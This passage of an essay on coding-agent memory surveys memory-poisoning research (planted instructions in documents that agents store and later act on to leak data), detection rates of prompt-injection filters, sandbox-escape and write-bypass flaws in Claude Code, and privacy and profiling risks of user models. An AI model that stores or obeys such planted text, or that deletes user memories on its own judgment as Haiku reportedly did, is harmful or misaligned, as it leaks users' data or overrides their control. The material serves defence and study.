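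Claude Code's rate for the later session is higher than its rate for storage, so the later-session rate presumably covers only trials in which the rule was already in memory. If so, multiplying each agent's two average rates suggests that roughly 55% of planted passages on Claude Code and 41% on OpenClaw would eventually have caused a leak.

These results don't contradict *Bad Memory*, because the two studies tested different models and attacks. Huang and colleagues ran Claude Code on DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3-Max, while Gadgil and colleagues used Anthropic's own models. Adding a note to memory is also easier than overwriting a file of trusted rules.

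On Claude Code, the storage rate also varied with the format of the planted passage, from 91.4% for plain text to 61.9% for a PDF and 47.5% for an image. The passage imitated a request from the user, and the plain-text version went straight into the task, so the agent had little evidence that the user hadn't written it.

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) show how much the choice of model can matter. They hid false memories about the user in documents such as news articles, legal filings and code, and tested six models set up mostly as chat assistants. The table covers memories meant to change an agent's actions. In those tests, each model could save memories itself, a separate model chose which to recall, and the later tasks ran in a simulated version of OpenClaw.

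| Model | Stored | Recalled for a related request | Acted on once recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 96% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 94% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 95% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0% | 95% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 88.5% | 95% | 80% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely stored these memories, but it acted on most of those it recalled. It stored false preferences and beliefs much more often, keeping 64.2% of them. A user model consists largely of preferences and beliefs, so the lower rate understates the risk.

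The choice of model doesn't fully explain the difference in results, because GPT-5.5 appears in both *Bad Memory* and *Hidden in Memory*. Pulipaka and colleagues had a language model refine the attack over repeated attempts, which probably made it much stronger than Gadgil and colleagues' early trials. The harness also mattered, since GPT-5.5 stored fewer false memories when the researchers gave it one modelled on Claude's or Gemini's. A developer running Claude Code on a Claude model therefore shouldn't treat 66.9% as her own risk or assume that a determined attacker would fail.

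A planted memory can also go unnoticed for a long time. In Pulipaka and colleagues' tests, agents recalled it for only 13% to 18% of unrelated requests, so a user might notice nothing unusual until she asked for something related. Huang and colleagues tested whether harmless tasks in between would weaken the effect. Across eight combinations of agent and office task, the average rate of later leaks fell from about 80% to 67% after five such tasks. They report no consistent decline, but in all eight combinations the rate was lower after five tasks than at the start.

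### How the harness makes poisoning easier

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, compared OpenClaw with Hermes Agent, running both on the same model, GPT-OSS-120B. They identify four ways in which content gets into long-term memory. The agent may:

- save something because the text it is reading tells it to;
- follow a standing instruction to save anything relevant;
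- keep something while compacting a long conversation;
- turn a completed task into a reusable skill.

They also describe nine weaknesses. Models can mistake data for instructions and lose track of where a statement came from. Harness prompts often contain vague rules about what to save, and compaction prompts lack instructions to separate trusted from untrusted sources. The other five weaknesses are in the software, such as the lack of any check between deciding to save something and saving it. A poisoned skill can become more established with use, because a self-improving agent may count each error-free run as evidence that the skill works.

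Hermes stored 66.67% of the planted instructions and OpenClaw stored 34.25%, averaged over the types of attack. Of the stored instructions, 64.70% affected a later session on Hermes and 17.40% on OpenClaw. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives the share of planted instructions that were stored and then affected a later session, about 43% for Hermes and 5% for OpenClaw.

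Hermes saves memories more readily than OpenClaw and loads its memory in every session, whereas OpenClaw recalls a memory only when the agent chooses to search for it. Hermes's design therefore spares the programmer from repeating that she wants small changes, but it also gives a planted preference more chances to take effect. These figures come from one model, and in some tests the researchers supplied the hostile content directly instead of having the agent find it with its tools.

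### Why filters miss false preferences

Dash and colleagues tested whether four existing defences against prompt injection also protect memory. In the table, "explicit attacks" contain recognisable signs of manipulation, such as commands, while "disguised attacks" look like ordinary facts or records of past work.

| Defence | All attacks detected | Explicit attacks detected | Disguised attacks detected | Harmless content flagged |
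|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38.33% | 51.67% | 18.34% | 0.33% |
| DataFilter | 23.00% | 28.86% | 10.74% | 53.33% |
| CommandSans | 52.33% | 68.33% | 28.34% | 45.00% |
| PromptArmor | 67.67% | 84.44% | 42.50% | 1.00% |

PromptArmor did best but still missed more than half of the disguised attacks. Adapting it to memory poisoning lowered its overall detection rate to 61.60%.

A false statement that contains no instruction is even harder to detect. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) added plainly worded falsehoods to a general assistant's memory, such as the wrong number of playlists for a user. The falsehoods were only 1.2% of the stored entries, but they cut accuracy on questions about the user's history from 85% to 30%. The memory system's content filter blocked none of the 360 falsehoods, though it caught 83.2% of indirect prompt injections in another test. Karunanidhi's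 company makes the system, so it had little reason to exaggerate the failure.

A filter would need the true number to reject a false entry about playlists. For "User prefers version 2 of this library", it would need the programmer's actual preference, which is what the memory is supposed to record.

### Fixes in Claude Code

Some attacks alter an agent's memory directly, without persuading the model to save anything. Cisco's researchers showed that a malicious software package could overwrite Claude Code's memory for every project on a machine once the user approved its installation. With poisoned memory, the agent recommended putting a secret key directly into shared source code and gave no warning. In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), Idan Habler of Cisco argues that organisations should govern agent memory as carefully as secrets and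 identities.

Anthropic responded in version 2.1.50 by removing user memories from the system prompt. This gives a poisoned memory less authority, but it doesn't stop a program from changing the file. According to Cisco, Anthropic considers the user's account on the machine fully trusted, including any programs running under it, and holds users responsible for vetting the packages they install. A malicious program with that much access could do plenty of harm without touching the agent's memory. But a developer who approves package installations out of habit also gives such a program a way to change what her agent remembers about her.

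Anthropic has also fixed three related flaws in Claude Code through automatic updates. OSV's *CVE 2026 25722* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, describes a way to write to Claude Code's protected folders without the user's confirmation. OSV's *CVE 2026 25723* (2026) describes another way to bypass its limits on writing files. An advisory in GitLab's database describes how code in a sandbox (an environment meant to contain it) could leave commands that would run outside the sandbox when Claude Code restarted. The fixes protect files from unauthorised changes, but the agent can still be misled into saving a false note through its normal memory feature.

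### Keeping false entries out

A harness can mark outside text and tell the model not to form memories from it. In Pulipaka and colleagues' tests, this reduced GPT-5.5's storage of false preferences and beliefs from 99.8% to 4.6%, but GPT-5.4 still stored 69.6%. The researchers also used an automated method to improve a written warning, which reduced Kimi K2.6's rate to 6.2%. When they adapted the attack to the warning, the rate rose to 64.6%. With the warning, the models still saved most memories that users directly asked them to save. Its effect on preferences that an agent infers from a user's behaviour is less clear.

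Huang and colleagues placed a reminder before and after the user's request, instructing the agent not to save rules from outside sources, or act on a stored rule in a way that could disclose information, unless the user explicitly confirmed. They tested the reminder on the calendar task, and the table shows the results with and without it.

| Measure | Claude Code | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Rule stored from an image | 65.6% → 2.2% | 50.0% → 0.0% |
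| Rule stored from a PDF | 83.3% → 6.7% | 53.3% → 0.0% |
| Rule stored from plain text | 96.7% → 84.4% | 100.0% → 66.7% |
| Leak in a later session, once stored | 96.7% → 96.7% | 97.8% → 96.7% |

The reminder usually stopped the agent from storing the rule when it came from an image or PDF, but was much less effective when it came from plain text. Once the rule was in memory, the reminder hardly reduced later leaks. By then the agent may have been treating the rule as the user's own wish, which would make a warning about outsiders seem irrelevant.

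The harness could instead require the programmer's approval before saving. Gadgil and colleagues recommend explicit review of changes to important instruction files. She might then notice that she had never mentioned version 2, but the requests would also interrupt her whenever the agent learned a real preference. If she approved most of them by habit, she could approve a false entry too. A reasonable compromise would be to save preferences from her own messages automatically and ask only about those that appeared after the agent had read outside material.

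That compromise requires a reliable record of where each entry came from. An agent's summary can destroy that record by making a sentence from a web page look like a first-hand note. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) therefore proposes fixing an entry's authority by its origin when the agent first writes it. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) warns against judging trust by content alone, because a false statement can seem trustworthy simply by sounding confident. It scores the source and the content separately and uses the lower score.

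Karunanidhi's system ranked memories by adding a bonus for trusted sources to a score for how closely each memory matched the question. At the original setting, the bonus had no detectable effect, because it could outweigh a difference in similarity of at most 0.175 and the false memories had gained 0.32 by resembling the questions. A larger bonus raised accuracy on a collection of mostly harmless outside content from 31.7% under attack to 70.0%. But when the correct answers came from outside sources, none of the memories containing them ranked high enough to be retrieved, and accuracy was 4.2%.

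A coding agent's project notes would be much less useful without knowledge from outside sources such as documentation, error messages and colleagues' comments. But the best evidence of a user's personal preferences comes from the user herself. A harness could save "user prefers" entries only when they follow from her own messages or edits, and still let outside sources contribute facts about the software. This rule would mainly miss preferences recorded elsewhere, such as in a colleague's notes or an old blog post, though she could still confirm those. Text that she pastes into a message would remain a problem, because the harness can't easily distinguish it from her own words.

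Defences also have drawbacks when nobody is attacking. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) tested four defences on ordinary conversations with a general assistant. One used a language model to judge each retrieved memory and discarded 2.2% of them, which affected 14.9% of questions. A blind review found a good reason for only 2 of 50 sampled removals. None of the defences reduced accuracy detectably, and using all four together increased token use by 4.5%. The defence that checks sources had nothing to block because every message counted as the user's, so the experiment doesn't show how much it would hinder a coding agent that reads outside material.

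### Limiting the harm after storage

Some false entries will get through, so it helps to limit what a memory can do. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) keeps the source of each memory in records controlled by the platform, not in text the model writes. Before the agent acts, the system checks those records to decide what the memory may authorise. Even a genuine stored preference shouldn't be enough to authorise sending data to a new address or installing software. With such a limit, the agent would have needed the user's approval before following the saved rule about calendar events and adding an outsider.

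With this limit, the user loses some automation. If she really wants a colleague invited to every meeting, she has to set that up explicitly or confirm it each time. The limit also gives little protection against a false preference that affects only the agent's advice, such as one that makes it recommend an insecure library. Gadgil and colleagues suggest a related system of tiers, in which less trusted files can supply facts but can't override safety rules.

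Review and rollback can remove a false entry that the other defences missed. An agent can help by reporting suspicious entries, as Opus did when it found the credit card instruction and offered to delete it. In a similar case, Haiku deleted the instruction on its own. Automatic deletion protects later sessions sooner than an offer to delete, but an agent that deletes whatever looks suspicious could also erase a real preference. The harness could instead disable the entry until the user decides whether to keep it.

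To undo the damage, the user needs to know when the false entry appeared and which sessions loaded it. Removing entries one at a time is better than restoring yesterday's memory file, which may also erase a day of legitimate preferences. She then has to check the work done while the entry was active. If the agent has already installed version 2 of the library, deleting the entry leaves the security hole in the project, and in the next session the agent may take the installed version as evidence of what she wants.

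## Privacy, user control and justified trust

An accurate entry can also harm the user if someone she didn't expect reads it. The programmer's preference for small changes is harmless, but the sessions the agent learned it from may also show that she asked four times how a database index works, fixed bugs at two in the morning, swore at the agent, and pasted in plans for a product her employer hasn't announced.

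### What a coding history reveals

Session logs are very detailed. *SWE-chat* (2026), the public collection behind the study of personal skills, held more than 229,000 prompts and 2 million tool calls by September 2026. The logging tool links sessions to the resulting code and marks whether the developer or the agent wrote each line. The developers had opted in and worked in public repositories. An employer that logged private work the same way could see what each developer asked for help with and how much of her code the agent wrote.

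A log can also contain secrets that the developer never typed. *SlotGuard* (2026) describes an audit in which an agent listed the programs running on a machine while debugging. One line included a command with a fallback value for an access key. The harness added the list to the conversation and sent it to the model's provider. Scanners can miss such a key because it sits inside a longer command. SlotGuard replaces secrets with tokens that only trusted software on the user's machine can turn back into the originals.

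A user model gathers scattered signals like these into one description. ToM-SWE prompts a language model to label the emotion in each of a developer's messages, with options including "frustrated", "confused" and "overwhelmed". It also prompts for an overall description of the developer based on recent sessions, including how often each emotion occurs. The sample profile also lists past sessions by date. One irritable message reveals little, but someone reading the profile could learn in a minute what would otherwise take days of reading logs. Huang and colleagues, who wrote skills from real developers' sessions, warn that this kind of summary can concentrate credentials and confidential information in a lasting profile, even when the code is public.

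A summary of a session can still contain private information. Zhou and colleagues say they protected the privacy of the developers in their field study by collecting no code or dialogue. But in an appendix, they describe summarising the same 209 sessions with a prompt that tells the model to keep the original messages as much as possible. The two statements would be consistent if the sessions were summarised on the developers' own machines, which may have happened, but the summaries would still contain much of what the developers wrote.

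### What the user said and what the system concluded

*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes memory, which holds facts extracted from what a user wrote, from inference, which draws conclusions she never stated. If she asks for help with an email requesting sick leave, a system could remember the request and infer that she feels pressure to keep working while ill. The invented examples below apply this distinction to coding.

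| What the log shows | What a system might infer | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| She asked four times how an index works | She is weak at databases | She was writing a guide for new colleagues |
| Her sessions often start after midnight | She works too late | She works with a team in another time zone |
| She wrote "no, still wrong" six times | She is easily frustrated | The agent failed six times |
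| She rejected every suggested test | She doesn't value testing | Another team writes the tests |

If a profile contains only inferences about a developer, without the messages they came from, neither the developer nor anyone else can check it. Monteiro and colleagues built a tool that lets users trace each inference back to its source messages. ToM-SWE's sample profile has no such links, so a reader could easily mistake a guess about a developer for something she said.

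### What people find in their memories

The best evidence on what assistants store about real users comes from ChatGPT. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from 80 users who had requested their data and donated it. Only 4% of the entries followed an explicit request to remember something. The researchers identified requests by words such as "remember" and "save", so they may have missed some, especially since most participants lived in continental Europe and may not always have written in English.

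About 28% of the ChatGPT memory entries contained personal data, and 7% contained data in the categories that EU law protects most strictly, such as health. Health information appeared in the memories of 35% of participants, although OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT not to save sensitive information unless asked. Just over half of the entries described a user's state of mind, such as a desire or a fear of failure. These percentages are approximate because GPT-4o labelled the entries, and it agreed with human reviewers 74% of the time on a sample of the legal categories. The researchers also judged that 84% of entries were directly grounded in what the user had written, so most of the privacy risk came from entries that were probably accurate.

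A coding agent's memory probably contains less about health and relationships than ChatGPT's, because people use ChatGPT for those topics as well as for work. But coding agents look for other revealing information. For example, Claude Code's "user" notes cover a person's role and expertise.

Some users don't know that an assistant remembers them between chats. *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) found that some users of chat assistants thought memory ended with the conversation, and started new chats to reset it. *Biased or Personalized?* (2026) asked 20 people to build personal websites with ChatGPT. Fifteen knew that information could carry over between chats, but only 12 knew about features such as Memory and Temporary Chat.

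Fourteen of the 20 participants had saved memories and reviewed them during the study. They found most entries accurate, though some were outdated or came from one-off conversations. One participant found their date of birth among the entries and decided to delete it. Some participants welcomed memory of a software project but not of themselves, which is close to softwareguru's case against personal memory in coding agents. Others were happy to be remembered if it improved the results.

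Monteiro and colleagues showed 18 regular ChatGPT users 215 inferences drawn from their own conversations. They were more curious than distressed, but most found at least one inference uncomfortable, either because it misrepresented them or because they didn't think the system should know it. They were much less comfortable with advertisers and outside apps using the inferences than with the provider using them. Similarly, a developer might accept a coding agent's notes on her weak spots if they lead to better explanations, but object if her manager sees them.

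### Who can hold or see the profile

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) recommends asking where information is stored and under what policy, rather than whether "the model" remembers it. For a coding agent, the answer can involve up to four parties.

Claude Code and the Codex command-line tool both keep their automatic notes on the user's machine. This gives her control over the files, but unless the model also runs locally, any note that the harness loads goes to the vendor with the rest of the context. Zhou and colleagues suggest running the ToM agent on the user's device while the coding agent runs in the cloud. The vendor would then receive the current session and the ToM agent's advice, but not the old sessions.

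The vendor may also hold the profile itself. Vaughan (2026), in *Dreaming V3 and the Codex CLI Memory Stack*, reports that ChatGPT keeps its memory in the cloud, separately from the Codex command-line tool's local notes. A Codex task opened inside ChatGPT can use the cloud memory, while one started from the terminal uses the local notes. So a developer could have two profiles with the same vendor, and correcting one wouldn't correct the other. It can also be hard to find out what a vendor does with the data. *Can You Trust Your Copilot?* (2025) describes coding assistants' privacy terms as too long and full of jargon for developers to tell what happens to the code they submit.

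A separate company can provide a coding agent's memory. *Codex CLI Memories* (Vaughan, 2026) describes Basic Memory, which stores notes as plain text that several agents can read, making it easier for a developer to switch agents. She can run it on her own machine or use the company's cloud service, but with the cloud service one more company holds a description of her.

Finally, her employer may own the laptop that holds the notes, pay for the account, or run the logging. Employers have legitimate reasons to control an agent's access because, as *Configurable AI Coding Assistants* (2026) notes, automatic personalisation may need private repositories and internal documents. But an employer can check whether an agent has exposed a customer's password without seeing its record of how often a developer sounded overwhelmed.

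### Using a profile to assess staff

A manager might want to use these profiles to see who needs training or who is most productive. Huang and colleagues say the profiles shouldn't be used for surveillance, performance evaluation or other consequential decisions. Zhou and colleagues also name unauthorised surveillance as a possible misuse, and recommend explicit consent, minimal retention and access controls. Neither paper reports an employer using profiles in these ways.

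Managers already judge developers on patchy evidence, and a profile based on actual work might be fairer than a manager's impression. Profiles could also show that a whole team is struggling with the same library, but the employer needs only a team total, with no names, to see that.

The evidence is misleading about individuals, because someone who asks the agent about everything she doesn't know leaves a long record of gaps, while a colleague who guesses leaves none. The claims can also be wrong. About one in eight claims in Huang and colleagues' skills lacked sufficient evidence. A mistake about someone's taste in commit messages is a small annoyance, but the same error rate would be serious in a promotion decision.

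Assessment would also change what developers tell the agent. After reviewing their stored memories, some participants in *Biased or Personalized?* said they might share less, and one planned to use temporary chats or disable memory for some tasks. A developer who fears that her questions will count against her may stop asking them, so the agent can't explain what she needs to know. Her profile would also become less accurate for both the agent and the manager.

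### What EU data-protection law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines profiling in Article 4(4) as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate aspects of a person. Its examples include "performance at work", "personal preferences", reliability and behaviour. A model of how a developer likes to work probably meets this definition, and a rating of her skills almost certainly does.

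Profiling is not illegal in itself. The controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to process the data, needs a legal basis for it and must respect the person's rights. Three of these matter most for a user model:

- Article 15 lets her find out what personal data the controller holds about her and obtain a copy. The participants in the study by Dash and colleagues used this right to get their ChatGPT histories, including the saved memories.
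- Article 16 lets her have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed.
- Article 17 lets her have data erased in certain circumstances, for example when the controller no longer needs it. There are exceptions, such as data needed for a legal claim.

Article 22 also restricts decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and are based solely on automated processing. This restriction would apply to an employer that automatically dismissed people based on a profile. It is less clear whether it would apply if a manager made the final decision but nearly always followed the score.

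It is also unclear how the right to correction applies to inferences. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an examiner's comments on an exam paper are the candidate's personal data. By analogy, an agent's note that the developer is "weak at databases" is her personal data, even though she never said it. But an opinion is harder to correct than a date of birth, since people may disagree about whether it is accurate. Adding her explanation to the entry may be the most practical remedy.

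Identifying the controller is also difficult. An employer that provides the agent will often be the controller, with the vendor processing data on its behalf. If the vendor also uses the sessions for its own purposes, such as improving its product, it is likely to be a controller for that use. A separate memory provider complicates this. Consent doesn't solve the problem, because European regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse their employer.

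### Comparing the controls

Most products let users read what they store. Claude Code's automatic notes are plain text files, and the command /memory opens them for editing or deletion, according to *Claude Code Memory*. Codex also keeps its notes in a local folder, and ChatGPT lets users review, update and delete saved memories. Reading everything can still be tedious. Claude Code stores notes by project, so a developer with ten projects may have to check ten partial descriptions of herself.

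It is harder to know when an entry has affected the agent's work. Claude Code's /context command lists the memory files in the context, but a listed file may not have influenced the result. People may also miss the influence. In *Biased or Personalized?*, 13 of the 20 participants noticed that ChatGPT had personalised the text of their websites, but none mentioned personalised design or code. Yet in a separate automated experiment, GPT-4.1 wrote an average of 165 lines of code for the personal websites of younger users and 138 for those of older ones. A developer who sees only her own website can't tell whether the model would have written it differently for someone of another age.

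Claude Code has an audit command that looks for outdated or conflicting instructions and proposes corrections, but changes nothing until the user agrees. According to Anthropic, the default audit covers instruction files, rules and skills. Automatic notes aren't on that list, although the user can direct the audit to a particular file or folder.

Claude Code's automatic memory is on by default, unlike Codex's, and users can turn it off with a command, a settings file or an environment variable. Codex also has an optional feature called Chronicle, which creates memories from what is on the screen. OpenAI's *Chronicle* advises users to pause the feature before meetings or when viewing sensitive content. Such content may include messages from colleagues who never agreed to this use, and their privacy depends on the user remembering to pause the feature.

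Preferences stored in plain text files are easy to move from one agent to another, but they may not have the same effect in the new agent. A note that applied to one project in Claude Code would apply to every project if the user copied it into Hermes Agent's USER.md. The user could prevent this by reviewing the entries before moving them, and could remove outdated ones at the same time.

### Why deletion may not be enough

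Deleting a profile may not delete the data the agent used to build it. In ToM-SWE, if the programmer deletes only the overall profile, the ToM agent can build a similar one from its session analyses the next time it updates its memory. The tool that edits the profile also has a backup option, so an older copy may still contain entries the programmer has removed.

OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* lists other records that Codex keeps besides its memories: logs, caches and, if the user has enabled it, a history file. The vendor, the employer or a memory provider may also have copies. To remove an inference for good, the user would need to turn off memory, delete the notes and the analyses, and then deal with the logs. If she leaves memory on, the agent may draw the same conclusion again from her next few sessions.

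Keeping the session logs lets the user check where an entry came from and helps her trace the effects of a planted memory. One compromise is to store a short quotation and a date with each entry and delete the full sessions after a few weeks. The quotation would usually be enough for her to contest a wrong inference, and a stolen profile would contain much less of her employer's code.

### When trust is justified

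Trust in an agent is justified when a user relies on it as much as its reliability on the task warrants. The task matters because an agent may write excellent commit messages and still miss unsafe database queries. A user model can make the agent's reliability on a given task harder to judge, because an agent that works in the user's style may seem competent at everything.

Suppose an agent makes 100 changes, of which 10 are faulty. The developer reviews a random 80% of them and notices every fault in those she reviews, so on average two faulty changes get through. After months of smooth work she reviews only 40%, and six get through. Even if the agent improves and makes only five faulty changes, three get through, one more than when she reviewed 80%. She may decide that the time she saves is worth it, but she should base that decision on the agent's improved reliability rather than her familiarity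 with it.

People can trust a coding assistant too much even when it knows nothing about them. *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026) summarises a 2023 experiment with 47 participants by Perry and colleagues. Participants with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe it was secure. Those who trusted the assistant less wrote more secure code. The models have improved greatly since then, so the size of the effect has probably changed.

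It is less certain whether personalisation adds to this problem, and *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) describes the link between personalisation and reliance as understudied. In the most relevant experiment, *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationship advice on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot remembered earlier conversations, another's had a description of the user based on a survey, and a control group's had no personal information.

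At the end, participants chose among the chatbot's suggestions for unusual uses of a household item, some of which were impossible. They believed part of their pay depended on giving plausible answers. The groups with personalised chatbots didn't accept significantly more impossible suggestions than the control group. The group with the remembering chatbot did accept a larger number of plausible suggestions, by about half a suggestion on average. This is weak evidence of harm, because accepting a good suggestion isn't over-reliance and the result came from an exploratory analysis that didn't correct for multiple comparisons.

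Familiarity had a clearer effect. Participants in all three groups rated the chatbot as more competent with each session and became more willing to follow its advice. The control group's chatbot kept nothing from one day to the next, so it couldn't have improved by learning about its users. Participants may have learned to ask better questions, which would justify some of the increase, but they may also just have got used to the chatbot. If developers react the same way, their trust will grow over time whether or not the agent has a user model.

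Memory may also affect how much people reveal. Akbulut and colleagues counted the personal details in participants' messages and found that the number rose fastest in the group whose chatbot had memory, although participants didn't report disclosing more. This result was also exploratory, and people have fewer reasons to share personal details when they are talking about code. If the effect does extend to coding agents, a user model could encourage people to disclose more sensitive information, which the model might then store.

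### The case for a readable profile

A user model could also help people trust an agent appropriately. Every language model has habits from its training, such as how much code it tends to change, and a developer can discover them only by watching it work. An agent without a profile also makes assumptions about her that she cannot look up. A profile puts some of the influences on the agent's behaviour into sentences she can read and correct. If it includes "prefers small changes; ask before adding packages", she knows what the agent is supposed to do and can recognise when it does something else.

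This argument is strongest for short profiles that the user has checked, and weaker when the agent ignores what it has stored. In the test with 29 rules, agents that had the full list still failed 45% of the checks, so reading the profile would often have led a developer to expect the wrong behaviour. The high acceptance rate in ToM-SWE's field study also does not show that the developers' trust was justified.

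A developer also can't judge how reliable the agent is from a profile of her preferences. She needs a record of the agent's performance. A note such as "missed unsafe queries in two of the last five reviews" would show her where to look more closely without revealing anything about her skills, mood or working hours.
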